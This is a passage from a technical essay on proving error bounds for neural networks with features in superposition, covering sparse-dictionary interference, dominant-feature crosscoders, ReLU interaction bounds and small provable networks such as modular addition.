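Adding a constant and a ReLU to each readout doesn't change the growth rate either. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, when each readout only has to give a higher value whenever its feature is on than when it is off. Any function that increases with its input keeps the readouts in the same order, so it can't separate values that a linear readout mixes up. The theorem applies to a single layer with one neuron per feature. Basis pursuit avoids the bound by decoding all the features together, and several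 layers of a network might do something similar. But a proof about the network has to follow what the next layer computes, so the existence of a better decoder doesn't reduce the interference that layer receives.

### Reading and writing directions

An SAE's decoder directions show how features are written into the activations. A neuron reads the activations with its own weights, which may point elsewhere. For example, let two features have the writing directions

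$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = (0.8,\,0.6),$$

with a large overlap of 0.8. The reading vectors $b_1 = (1, -\tfrac43)$ and $b_2 = (0, \tfrac53)$ recover both features perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's writing direction. The cost is that both reading vectors have length $\tfrac53$, so they amplify any residual by that factor.

Garg and colleagues show that this can happen on a large scale. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, and set

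$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^* .$$

With $\lambda = 3$, any two writing directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two reading directions. A feature's own reading and writing directions have a cosine of about 0.1. The readouts still work because $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ stays small whenever $i \neq j$. This arrangement needs longer vectors and more dimensions. If all the vectors must have a length close to 1, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide for the readouts to be accurate.

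High coherence in a decoder is therefore not evidence that the network suffers from interference. A proof should sort the inner products between the neurons' weights and the decoder directions, and use coherence only for a feature read along its own decoder direction. One can also choose a small network's weights so that these inner products are small from the start.

### What happens as features become denser

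For fixed directions and $k$ active latents, typical interference grows as $\sqrt{k}$, while the worst case can grow as fast as $k$. The width needed to keep the worst case small grows nearly as $k^2$. With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, even the lowest conceivable coherence guarantees an error below 0.5 only for up to 25 active latents. For 10 active latents, the guaranteed error bound could be as low as 0.19. Lowering the bound to 0.1 for 100 active latents through coherence alone would take at least 500,000 dimensions in a layer with at least twice as many latents as dimensions.

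Very sparse dictionaries are better for such a theorem, but they tend to leave larger residuals and may cause more feature splitting and absorption. One can instead treat the densest latents as coordinates with known ranges, as suggested earlier, so that they no longer count towards $k$. Their contributions still enter every readout, but a proof can bound them closely by dividing those ranges into narrower intervals.

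The proof can also limit the total strength of the active latents instead of their number. The description of the convex hull implies that the sorted bound stays the same if any number of latents may be active, as long as their strengths add up to at most $k$. If 100 latents are active but their strengths add up to at most 15, the best possible coherence bound for the larger dictionary falls from 1.93 to 0.29. A checker can test this condition by adding up a token's latent values, and tokens that exceed the limit go into the leftover case. But an error of 0.29 can still hide any feature weaker than that, which would include most of the active latents if most of them are weak.

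## Carrying the bound through a nonlinear layer

Sorting gives the exact range of a single weighted sum, and of a single ReLU applied to it. To carry the bound through a whole layer, a proof must also determine the combined output of thousands of neurons for the features active on a token. Sending each feature through the layer alone and adding up the results is the simplest approach, but it gives wrong answers wherever a neuron responds nonlinearly.

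### One neuron and two features

If a ReLU neuron has a constant of 0, and one active feature adds 3 to its sum while another subtracts 2, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2)=1$. The first feature alone would give 3 and the second alone would give 0, so adding the separate outputs overestimates the true output by 2. A threshold can cause the opposite error. If the constant is $-1.5$ and each feature adds 1, the neuron outputs 0 for either feature alone and 0.5 for both.

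Features don't always interact in this way. If the neuron's constant is 5, contributions of 3 and $-2$ give outputs of 8 and 3 separately and 6 together. The neuron outputs 5 with no features, and $8+3-5=6$, so the effects add up exactly. The same is true of any neuron that stays on or stays off throughout a case, so features interact only at the undecided neurons.

### Checking features singly, in pairs or in larger groups

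A proof can send any number of features through the layer together. With a dictionary of $m$ latents, handling them one at a time takes only $m$ checks, but Gross told Filan that the result would be poor because such a proof can't establish which feature is strongest at a neuron. It has to treat each active feature as the strongest and count all the others as errors of that size. With 100 active features, each has 99 large error terms.

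Checking every pair of features takes about $m^2$ checks and allows the proof to compare features. The proof can then treat one feature as *dominant* at each neuron and count only what the others add as error. Suppose each of 100 active features can contribute at most 1 to a neuron's sum. If the features are checked one at a time, the error terms from the other 99 could total 99. If the pair checks show that none of those 99 contributes more than 0.02 where the dominant feature dominates, the total is at most 1.98.

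Filan objected that a set of three or five features might cause an effect that no pair shows, as in the earlier neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2+f_3-2)$. Gross replied that the error terms must account for more when the groups are smaller, and for this neuron they account for enough. When all three features have strength 1, the dominant one alone gives an output of 0, while the true output is 1. The other two add 2 to the sum, so the proof allows for an error of 2. Bounding contributions to the neuron's *sum* therefore covers the effect, although a table of pairwise *outputs* would miss it.

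Gross gave two reasons for starting with pairs. A proof that can't identify the strongest feature is unlikely to give anything sensible, and one dominant feature might be enough at many points in the network. He expected to need more in plenty of places. The pair terms would show where, and the proof could use triples or quadruples only there. He compared this to physics, where one often keeps the quadratic term of a Taylor series and drops the rest. The comparison is weak for ReLUs because they have no Taylor series at the threshold, which is where features interact.

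Going straight to triples everywhere could take more computation than it saves. The crosscoder has 1.18 million pairs, about one for every two of the 2.1 million stories in its training data, but 603 million triples, about 287 per story. If the average story has fewer than 287 tokens, checking all the triples takes more runs than there are tokens in the dataset.

Some evidence suggests that only a small share of pairs matters, but it comes from describing activations rather than following a layer's computation. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs whose decoders include extra terms for pairs and triples of latents, each scaled by the product of the latents' strengths. One pair term combines a latent for stars with a latent for coffee and tea to represent Starbucks. In the name "Investing.com", a triple term combines latents for the ending "-ing", the stock market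 and investing. For GPT-2 small, about 292,000 of some 50 million candidate pairs (0.6%) had more than a negligible interaction.

A proof would still have to bound the other 99.4%. Choosing the most frequent pairs wouldn't identify the important ones, since the correlation between interaction strength and co-occurrence was only 0.06. The extra terms didn't shrink the residual either. The mean squared error on GPT-2 small was 0.55 with them and 0.52 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

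Research on how the words of a prompt interact suggests faster ways to look for larger groups. According to *SPEX* (2025), listing all interactions of up to $d$ among $n$ inputs takes at least on the order of $n^d$ steps, but a search that assumes only a few of them matter takes far fewer. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found that larger interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs, so a search can build up from pairs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which a few small interactions determine nearly all of a model's output, but one condition is that very large interactions have negligible effects. These methods could help a prover decide where to use triples, but they can't prove that no other interactions exist, and a search that builds up from pairs would miss the three-feature neuron.

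### The error at one layer

The bound in *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses an approximation that keeps only the constant $b_n$ of each neuron $n$ and the contribution of one dominant latent, $d(n)$. Latent $i$ adds $t_{ni} = c_{ni} f_i$ to the neuron's sum, where $c_{ni}$ is again the effect of one unit of the latent. The dominant latent is the one with the largest $|t_{ni}|$.

To bound the error, we need only one fact about the ReLU. Its slope is never more than 1, so it never enlarges a difference:

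$$|\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y)| \le |x-y| .$$

Let $x$ be the neuron's full sum and $y$ the sum with only the dominant latent. The constant appears in both and cancels, which leaves

$$\Big|\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_n+\sum_i t_{ni}\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_n+t_{n,d(n)}\big)\Big| \;\le\; \Big|\sum_{i\ne d(n)} t_{ni}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{i\neq d(n)}|t_{ni}| .$$

The neuron adds its output to the layer's output along a fixed vector $o_n$, so an error of 1 in the neuron becomes an error of length $\|o_n\|$. Over all the neurons, the interaction error is at most

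$$\sum_n \|o_n\| \sum_{i\ne d(n)} |t_{ni}| .$$

The original derivation replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $|x|$ and keeps the constants in the error. Starting from the difference gives the same contributions without the constants.

Suppose four latents add $3$, $-1$, $0.5$ and $0.2$ to a neuron with no constant, and $\|o_n\|$ is 0.4. The true output is 2.7, and the approximation, which keeps only the first contribution, gives 3. The three dropped contributions add up to $-0.3$, so the middle expression above gives the error exactly. Their absolute values add up to 1.7. After multiplying by 0.4, the true error is 0.12 and the final bound is 0.68. The bound becomes looser still when the proof adds these amounts over thousands of neurons, because it assumes that all the neurons' errors push the layer's output in the same direction.

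The model in the experiments probably uses a version of GELU instead of ReLU. Hugging Face's page for *TinyStories-Instruct-33M* labels it as a GPT-Neo model, and the site's configuration file for TinyStories-33M, a sibling that is also a GPT-Neo model, specifies a version of GELU. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that its slope reaches a maximum of about 1.129 at $x=\sqrt2$. GELU can therefore enlarge a difference slightly, so the interaction bound has to be about 13% larger.

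The proof also has to compare the approximation with the activations that the crosscoder decodes after the layer. If we fix which neurons a latent dominates, the latent's contribution to this mismatch depends only on its strength, so the proof can tabulate that contribution in advance. The proof then adds any error already present in the layer's input.

To measure the interaction between two latents, *Interactions between crosscoder features* takes a single term of the bound. If latent $i$ is dominant at neuron $n$, the interaction of latent $j$ with it there is

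$$I_n(i,j) = \frac{\|o_n\|\,|t_{nj}|}{N},$$

where $N$ reflects the typical size of the activations after the layer and makes different layers comparable. The strength of the dominant latent doesn't appear in the formula.

This quantity can be large even when the latents don't interact nonlinearly. If two latents add 3 and 1 to a neuron with no constant, the output is 4, the sum of their separate outputs, yet the measure counts the 1 as an error. It detects that several latents use the same neuron. A tighter proof could treat neurons that stay on throughout a case as linear, ignore those that stay off, and count these errors only at the rest.

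### Several dominant features

When two latents add 3 and 2.9 to a neuron, keeping only one leaves an error almost as large as the signal. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore proposes an extension that keeps the $q$ strongest latents. Let $A$ be their total contribution and $B$ that of all the others, and leave out the constant. The derivation contains the step

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)=\mathrm{ReLU}(A)+\mathrm{ReLU}(B),$$

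which is false in general. For $A=3$ and $B=-2$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 3. The left side is never larger than the right, so the step does hold with $\le$ in place of the equals sign. But this only limits the neuron's output from above, and an error bound also needs a limit from below.

The fact that a ReLU never enlarges a difference gives both limits, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)$ is always within $|B|$ of $\mathrm{ReLU}(A)$. The repaired bound is

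$$\Big|\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)-\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i)\Big| \;\le\; |B| + \Big|\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\Big| ,$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_q$ are the contributions of the strongest latents and $I_{ij}$ is the Shapley–Taylor index of a pair of them. The absolute value around the second sum is essential. If the only contributions are 3 and $-2$, the pair's index is $1-3-0=-2$, and an error can't have a negative size. The paper's worked formula for two latents does include the absolute value, although its general one doesn't.

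Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define the index by switching features on one at a time in a random order. For each pair, let $T$ be the set of features that come before both. The joint effect of the pair on top of $T$ is

$$\delta_{ij}F(T)=F(T\cup\{i,j\})-F(T\cup\{i\})-F(T\cup\{j\})+F(T),$$

and the index is its average over all orders:

$$I_{ij}=\frac{2}{q}\sum_{T}\frac{\delta_{ij}F(T)}{\binom{q-1}{|T|}} .$$

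The value for a single feature $i$ is $F(\{i\})-F(\varnothing)$. The values for all single features and pairs always add up to $F$ with every feature on minus $F$ with none on. For a ReLU without a constant, the pair values therefore add up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(A)-\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i)$, which is why they appear in the bound.

For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2+f_3-2)$, the index divides the three-way effect among the pairs. The joint effect of features 1 and 2 is 0 if feature 3 is off and 1 if it is on, so their index is $\tfrac23\big(0+\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac13$. The other two pairs get the same value by symmetry, and the three values add up to the output of 1.

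Computing the index exactly takes $2^q$ evaluations of the neuron, which is practical if $q$ is 2 or 3. For the full active sets in the experiments, the researchers averaged over a sample of random orders instead. Their GPU program was over 100 times as fast as a standard library and agreed with it to within 1%. Sampling is fine for an experiment, but it doesn't give the guaranteed bound that a proof needs.

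A proof can also avoid counting the pair terms as errors by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(A)$ for the strongest latents together, which leaves an error of at most $|B|$. With contributions of 5, $-4$ and 1, the true output is 2. Keeping only the strongest latent gives 5, an error of 3. Keeping the two strongest gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(5-4)=1$, an error of 1. But the output then depends on two strengths, so the proof needs a two-dimensional table for each pair instead of a curve for each latent.

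### Training a crosscoder to have dominant features

How well one dominant latent describes a neuron depends partly on the dictionary, and training can improve the fit. The main experiments in *Interactions between crosscoder features* use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple stories from instructions. The crosscoder has 1,536 latents and reconstructs the activations at 17 points in the model, before and after the attention and MLP layers.

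In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent supplies an average of 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron's sum. The other latents together contribute more than twice as much as the dominant one, so the error bound is larger than the signal. To reduce their contribution, the researchers added a penalty on the average absolute contribution of all non-dominant latents. The last column of the table gives the ratio for a neuron with exactly the share in the first column.

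| Share of the dominant latent | Increase in reconstruction loss | Other contributions relative to the dominant one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | — | 2.33 |
| 60% | Almost none | 0.67 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

These shares are averages over neurons, layers and tokens, so they don't bound the error on any particular token.

The researchers also tested whether the dominant latents account for most of the second MLP layer's effect on the model's predictions. They removed the contributions of chosen latents at every neuron in that layer and measured how well the model predicted text. They scored the result on a scale where 1 is the original model's loss and 0 is the loss with all the layer's features removed. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron retained 63% of the full reconstruction's score, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder.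 With a stronger penalty, removing the dominant latent lowered the score by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for removing the second largest.

At the setting where the dominant share is 80%, the strong penalty raises the reconstruction loss by only 20% but halves the full reconstruction's score in the second layer, compared with the ordinary crosscoder. The score also falls with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even with all latents kept. We would therefore learn little about the model from a tight bound on interactions in the last layer, because the features there recover so little of its performance.

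The trade-off between the dominant share and the reconstruction loss looked much the same for Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and for crosscoders with up to eight times as many latents as the model has dimensions. But in a small transformer trained on modular addition, the reconstruction broke down when the penalty pushed the dominant share above 60%. Each neuron in that transformer combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and both carry necessary information, so a proof for such a network needs at least two dominant features per neuron.

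The penalty hardly affected how easy the latents were to label, at least as judged by the language model GPT-4o. The model wrote a short explanation of each latent, then used it to predict which examples would activate that latent. It correctly identified 88% of the activating examples for the penalised crosscoder and 90% for the ordinary one. For non-activating examples, the figures were 92% and 91%.

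The lists of the most similar latents include one pair whose directions have a cosine above 0.95 for the ordinary crosscoder, and 14 such pairs for the penalised one. In one of the 14, one latent is for the comma after "Once upon a time" and the other is for the comma after "One day". The penalty may be lowering the measured interactions partly by splitting features into near-copies for different contexts. That would be a drawback, because it would increase the number of active sets and raise the coherence.

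In the ordinary crosscoder, a single latent for conflict and plot twists is involved in all 20 of the strongest interactions. With the penalty, the strongest interaction falls from 0.29 to 0.10, and the strongest interactions involve many latents. If a few latents cause most of the interactions, a proof could treat them like dense latents, as coordinates with narrow ranges, and apply the dominant-feature bound to the rest.

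Farnik and colleagues used a different penalty to simplify what an MLP does to features. They trained paired SAEs on the MLP's input and output, and penalised the slope of each active output latent with respect to each active input latent. On Pythia-410m, this brought many more of the slopes close to zero with little loss in reconstruction. When they lowered an input latent by 1, the slope correctly predicted the change in the output latent for 97.7% of the latent pairs they sampled.

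This is encouraging for a proof that follows one latent at a time, but it doesn't show that latents combine additively. The product $f_1f_2$ is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, but it is zero when only one factor is nonzero. The remaining 2.3% of pairs could also contain the worst cases, and a proof would require finding and bounding them.

### When the dominant feature changes with every token

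In the experiments, the dominant latent at a neuron can be different for every token. This makes the measured errors smaller, but the proof sketched in *Interactions between crosscoder features* requires each latent's effect to depend only on its own strength. If other active latents determine which neurons a latent dominates, its effect can't be tabulated in advance.

Finding the dominant latents separately for each token doesn't save any work. With 3,072 neurons and 20 active latents, computing all the contributions takes 61,440 multiplications. Adding those contributions gives the exact sum at every neuron, and the checker can apply the activation function to it directly, which leaves no interaction error to bound. A bound is therefore useful only if it covers many tokens at once.

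One way to get such a bound is to make a table of pairs that holds for all strengths up to the limits $u_i$. Where latent $i$ dominates latent $j$, the contribution of $j$ can exceed neither its own maximum nor that of $i$. For each pair, let

$$E_{ij}=\sum_n \|o_n\|\,\min\big(|c_{ni}|\,u_i,\;|c_{nj}|\,u_j\big).$$

The interaction error on any token is then at most the sum of $E_{ij}$ over all pairs of its active latents, whichever latents dominate. Building the table for the crosscoder and one layer takes about 3.6 billion comparisons. After that, bounding the error on a token with 20 active latents takes 190 look-ups.

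The table would probably be very loose. If 20 latents contribute equally to a neuron, the 19 non-dominant ones add up to 19 times a single contribution, while summing over all 190 pairs gives 190 times that contribution. The penalty also helps less here, because it reduces the contributions that occur in the training text, not the largest ones the limits allow.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests using the fact that the dominant latents at each neuron are strongly correlated across tokens. One could group tokens that have the same pattern of dominant latents and precompute each latent's effect for each group. Each group would then be a case that specifies both the active set and the dominant latent at every neuron, so this would shorten the proof only if the same patterns recur often.

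### Attention, normalisation and gated neurons

Bounding an attention layer requires bounding both the weights it gives to positions and the information it copies from them. For the weights, *Interactions between crosscoder features* subtracts the average activations at each position and trains the crosscoder on what remains. The score between a query position and a key position then splits into four terms. The first depends only on the two averages and shows whether the head favours nearby positions. The second shows which key tokens attract attention whatever the query is. The third depends on the query's features and the average key. It has little effect because it tends to change all the scores by about the same amount, and the softmax cancels any equal change. The fourth is the sum over pairs of query and key latents given earlier.

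*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar sum over pairs of SAE latents, but approximates the normalisation step before the attention layer. The softmax then magnifies any errors in the scores. If every score can be wrong by up to $\eta$, each attention weight can be wrong by a factor of up to $e^{2\eta}$, because errors can raise one score while lowering all the others.

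Even if the table of query–key interactions has only a few large entries, dropping the small ones can therefore cause a large error. With 20 active latents at each position, an attention score is the sum of 400 pair terms. If each dropped term is at most 0.01 and nearly all of them are dropped, the score can be wrong by about 4. The attention weight could then be wrong by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. A useful bound would have to keep more terms or show that the small ones mostly cancel. The information that attention copies needs its own bound, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* leaves open.

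Layer normalisation makes every feature's effect depend on all the others. It subtracts the average of the activation vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so a strong feature can shrink the contributions of all the rest. A feature case can bound this effect if its intervals and residual limit keep the standard deviation within a known range. If the range is 2 to 2.5, for example, the layer multiplies every contribution by a factor between 0.4 and 0.5. The bound becomes useless if the standard deviation can approach zero. *Interactions between crosscoder features* mentions the option of using networks without layer normalisation, such as the version of GPT-2 that Stefan Heimersheim fine-tuned in 2024 to remove it.

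Farnik and colleagues point out that recent language models tend to use MLPs with gated units, which multiply two sums together after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. If two features add $a_1$ and $a_2$ to one sum and $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the other, the product contains the terms $a_1h_2$ and $a_2h_1$ even where the nonlinear function is a straight line. The effect of an error in one sum also grows with the size of the other sum. A fixed factor such as 1 or 1.129 is therefore not enough, and the proof needs an upper limit on both sums in every case.

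## Small networks in which few cases are enough

Bounds for language models are loose partly because nobody chose how the neurons mix the features. Proofs give tighter bounds for some small networks whose weights people have designed or worked out in detail. In a few of these networks, one bound covers every sparse combination of features even though the neurons are nonlinear.

### Computing many ANDs with shared neurons

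Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, design a layer for a task they call the *universal AND*. The input consists of $m$ features, each either on (1) or off (0), with at most $k$ on at a time. For every pair of features, one must be able to read from the layer whether both are on. One neuron per pair would be enough, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$ is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, but this takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons. The construction shares each neuron among many pairs instead:

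1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it the constant $-1$. If $n$ of its features are on, it outputs $n-1$, or 0 if none are.
2. To read off the pair $a$ and $b$, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

If $a$ and $b$ are both on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Other active features that connect to the same neurons cause interference. Averaging reduces this interference, because few of the neurons that $a$ and $b$ share also connect to any particular third feature.

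Suppose $a$ and $b$ share ten neurons, every other feature connects to at most one of the ten, and at most four features are on. If $a$ and $b$ are both on, the neurons' average output is between 1 and 1.2. If only one of them is on, up to three other active features can raise the average to at most 0.3. If neither is on, the worst case has all four active features on the same neuron, which then outputs 3, so the average is at most 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 therefore always determines correctly whether $a$ and $b$ are both on.

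More generally, let $\rho$ be the largest share of any pair's neurons that also connect to one particular other feature. The error is then at most

$$(k-1)\,\rho$$

for every pair and every set of at most $k$ active features. If one or both features of the pair are on, each other active feature adds at most $\rho$ to the average, and there are at most $k-1$ others. If neither is on, up to $k$ others can be, but a neuron with $n$ active features outputs only $n-1$, which is at most $\frac{k-1}{k}n$.

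Since $\rho$ depends only on the weights, a checker can compute it by going through every pair of features with every third feature. For 1,536 features, this means computing 1.8 billion ratios, whatever $k$ is, and it covers all $2^{150}$ sets of 20 features. The argument works because the weights are never negative and the readout is an average, so interference can at most add up.

Hänni and colleagues show that random weights almost always keep the error small. If each connection exists with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of neurons, a pair shares about $\log^4 m$ neurons and $\rho$ shrinks roughly as $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$. For a fixed $k$, a width of order $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for an error below $\varepsilon$. This takes fewer neurons than using one per pair only when $m$ is very large. If we ignore constant factors and use natural logarithms, a million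 features and an error of 0.1 would need about 130 billion neurons, roughly a quarter of the number of pairs.

A layer with ordinary random starting weights also works, so one can read off the ANDs before any training. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a feature may be readable from a network that doesn't use it. Splitting a proof into cases by such a feature would not tighten any bound.

The input features can also be in superposition, which raises the required width to about $\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Interference then builds up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce it. With these layers, a network of width $d$ can perform many successive logical steps on about $d^{1.5}$ features. Unlike the one-layer result, this theorem does not cover every sparse input, though the fraction it leaves out is negligible.

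A guarantee for every pair is much stronger than a low average error. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a layer can have an expected error rate below one in $10^{21}$, averaged over its ANDs, and still get at least one AND wrong on most inputs if it computes enough of them.

### Storing features takes less room than computing them

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many neurons a network needs to compute $m'$ chosen ANDs when its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. They prove a lower bound by counting. If the architecture is fixed, different lists of ANDs need different weights. There are so many possible lists that the weights must contain at least on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and each layer is an $n\times n$ matrix, $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m'\log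 m'}$. The argument works for any activation function, and a more careful version allows errors on some inputs.

They also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons per layer and $m'\log^2 m'$ weights in total. The last column of the table ignores constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Task | Neurons needed | For a million features |
|---|---|---|
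| Store the features | $\log m'$ | 20 |
| Compute them, lower bound | $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ | 4,500 |
| Compute them, by construction | $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ | 20,000 |

Shi and colleagues specify that the gap concerns networks that can compute any list of ANDs in the family, given the right weights. A particular task may need fewer neurons, as the universal AND does.

For inputs that appear in only a few ANDs, the construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons, called an *output channel*. Both inputs connect to every neuron in the set, and each neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$. The channels overlap, so some neurons also receive the inputs of other ANDs. Later steps average over each channel and apply thresholds, which turn weak signals into exactly 0 and strong ones into exactly 1.

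This cleaning step would be very useful in a proof by cases, because the next layer starts without error from the previous one. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also attributes Adler and Shavit's capacity to thresholding after each stage. Their capacity grows nearly as the square of the width, compared with the width to the power 1.5 for Hänni and colleagues.

The exact result assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order $v\,2^v\log m$. For 20 active features, $v\,2^v$ is already about 21 million, so the construction isn't realistic for a layer with as many active features as the crosscoder.

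### Reading a trained network's codes

Training can produce similar channels without anyone designing them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call this *feature channel coding*. One of their networks has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. They trained it on a formula that divides the inputs into eight pairs and is true if both inputs in at least one pair are on.

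Putting the columns for each pair side by side reveals a pattern in weights that otherwise look random. The two inputs of a pair have almost identical weights into each neuron that pushes the output towards "true". Inputs 3 and 11 share a code of six neurons, and inputs 9 and 13 share a code of four. Two neurons belong to both codes.

Adler and colleagues could recover the formula without running the network. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the other input whose values correlated most closely with its own. Given enough training data, this almost always found every pair. They saw similar codes for formulas with negated inputs, for formulas that join ORs by AND, and for a one-dimensional version of a vision task. For networks with 32 inputs and formulas with four-variable clauses, errors began when the number of clauses reached the number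 of hidden neurons.

They prove no error bound for any trained network. The guarantees they cite are for Adler and Shavit's construction, and the trained networks differ from it in a way that matters for a proof. For example, inputs 3 and 4 don't form a pair, but both have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4, which wrongly push the output towards "true". Neuron 3 offsets this with a negative signal. A proof that only added up the overlaps would leave out this offset and give a looser bound. This network is small enough, though, to check by running all 65,536 inputs.

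Training does not always lead to codes like these. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks on the universal AND and found dense circuits, and *The Ball and the Box* warns that learned solutions need not use the mechanism of the theoretical constructions. A proof therefore has to establish each network's code from its weights.

### Modular addition as an integral

The networks with actual proofs solve algebra problems. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Attention is fixed so that it weights both numbers equally, and 512 ReLU neurons compute the nonlinear part.

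The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, which are multiples of $2\pi/59$. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own angle $\phi_i$. Apart from a factor that all the neurons of that frequency share, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\omega(a+b)/2+\phi_i))$. It then adds this to the score of each possible answer $c$ with a weight close to $\cos(\omega c+2\phi_i)$. The angles spread almost evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

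$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big)\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Each neuron thus acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues set aside the linear half of the ReLU, which a table can handle exactly. The remaining curve has a slope of at most 2 for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the error is at most

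$$2\sum_i\int_{\text{rectangle } i}|\phi-\phi_i|\,d\phi ,$$

plus a small term for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly $2\phi_i$. Neither expression contains $a$, $b$ or $c$. A single pass over the neurons therefore bounds this error for all 3,481 inputs and all 59 answers.

With $N$ perfectly even rectangles, the sum is $2\pi^2/N$. The main network has an average of 128 neurons for each of its four frequencies, which would give a bound of 0.15 on a quantity whose average size is 0.85. The real angles and widths are less even. The proved error bounds range from 48% to 70% of the quantity's average size, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. Much of the gap arises because regions with too much rectangle area often lie next to regions with too little. Their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no quick way to prove by how much.

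They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output. Across the 358 combinations of network and frequency in those 100, the integral was a close approximation in 82%, and the median bound on its error was 47% of the quantity's average size. The bound covers only each neuron's main frequency, so it does not yet guarantee the network's accuracy. Secondary frequencies matter because the shared factor $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$ can be close to zero. A secondary frequency, usually twice the main one, makes up for the weak signal on those inputs.

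### One calculation for 14,400 inputs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) obtained guarantees of accuracy. Its networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn. In the simplest circuit they found, the five objects correspond to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The circuit has a neuron, or a few neurons that act as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

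Changing the input permutes the points, so each neuron computes what another neuron did before, and the sum over all the pairs stays the same. In an idealised network made of such circuits, an answer's score depends only on how that answer relates to the right one. The right answer therefore outscores the best wrong answer by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and running the idealised network once is enough to find that margin.

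A program turns this into a proof. It takes the real network and labels that give each neuron's place in a circuit, builds the idealised network and computes the margin. It then bounds how far the real scores can differ from the ideal ones on each input, and counts the network as correct on that input if the bound is smaller than the margin. The result is still true if some labels are wrong, though it may be weaker.

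Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The difference should grow for larger groups, because brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the proof takes time proportional to the square. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. In many of the failures, a circuit lacked neurons for some pairs of points, or a vector that should be the same for all the circuit's neurons varied. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without these faults. An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time.

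### Symmetry is not sparsity

Neither of these proofs uses a sparse list of active features. In modular addition, the cosines and sines of all the chosen frequencies are present on nearly every input, so almost all inputs have the same active set, and knowing it adds almost nothing to the proof. This fits the earlier finding that a crosscoder trained to have one dominant latent per neuron failed on such a network.

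A symmetry lets a proof treat two inputs as one case. If switching between them only exchanges the roles of the neurons, a bound for one holds for the other with no loss. Sparsity only limits how many features can contribute, so the proof must still allow for overlaps that differ between active sets.

Symmetry can also reduce the number of active sets a proof has to check. Five features stored as the corners of a pentagon have 32 possible active sets, but only eight are distinct once sets that match after turning or reflecting the pentagon are counted as one. For example, all the sets with two active features reduce to two cases, one where the features are neighbours and one where they are not. The reduction is valid only if the features have the same range of strengths and the next layer treats all the corners alike. Random constructions have a looser version of this symmetry, because the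 same estimate applies to every pair of features when all the connections follow the same random rule.

### Choosing directions with known overlaps

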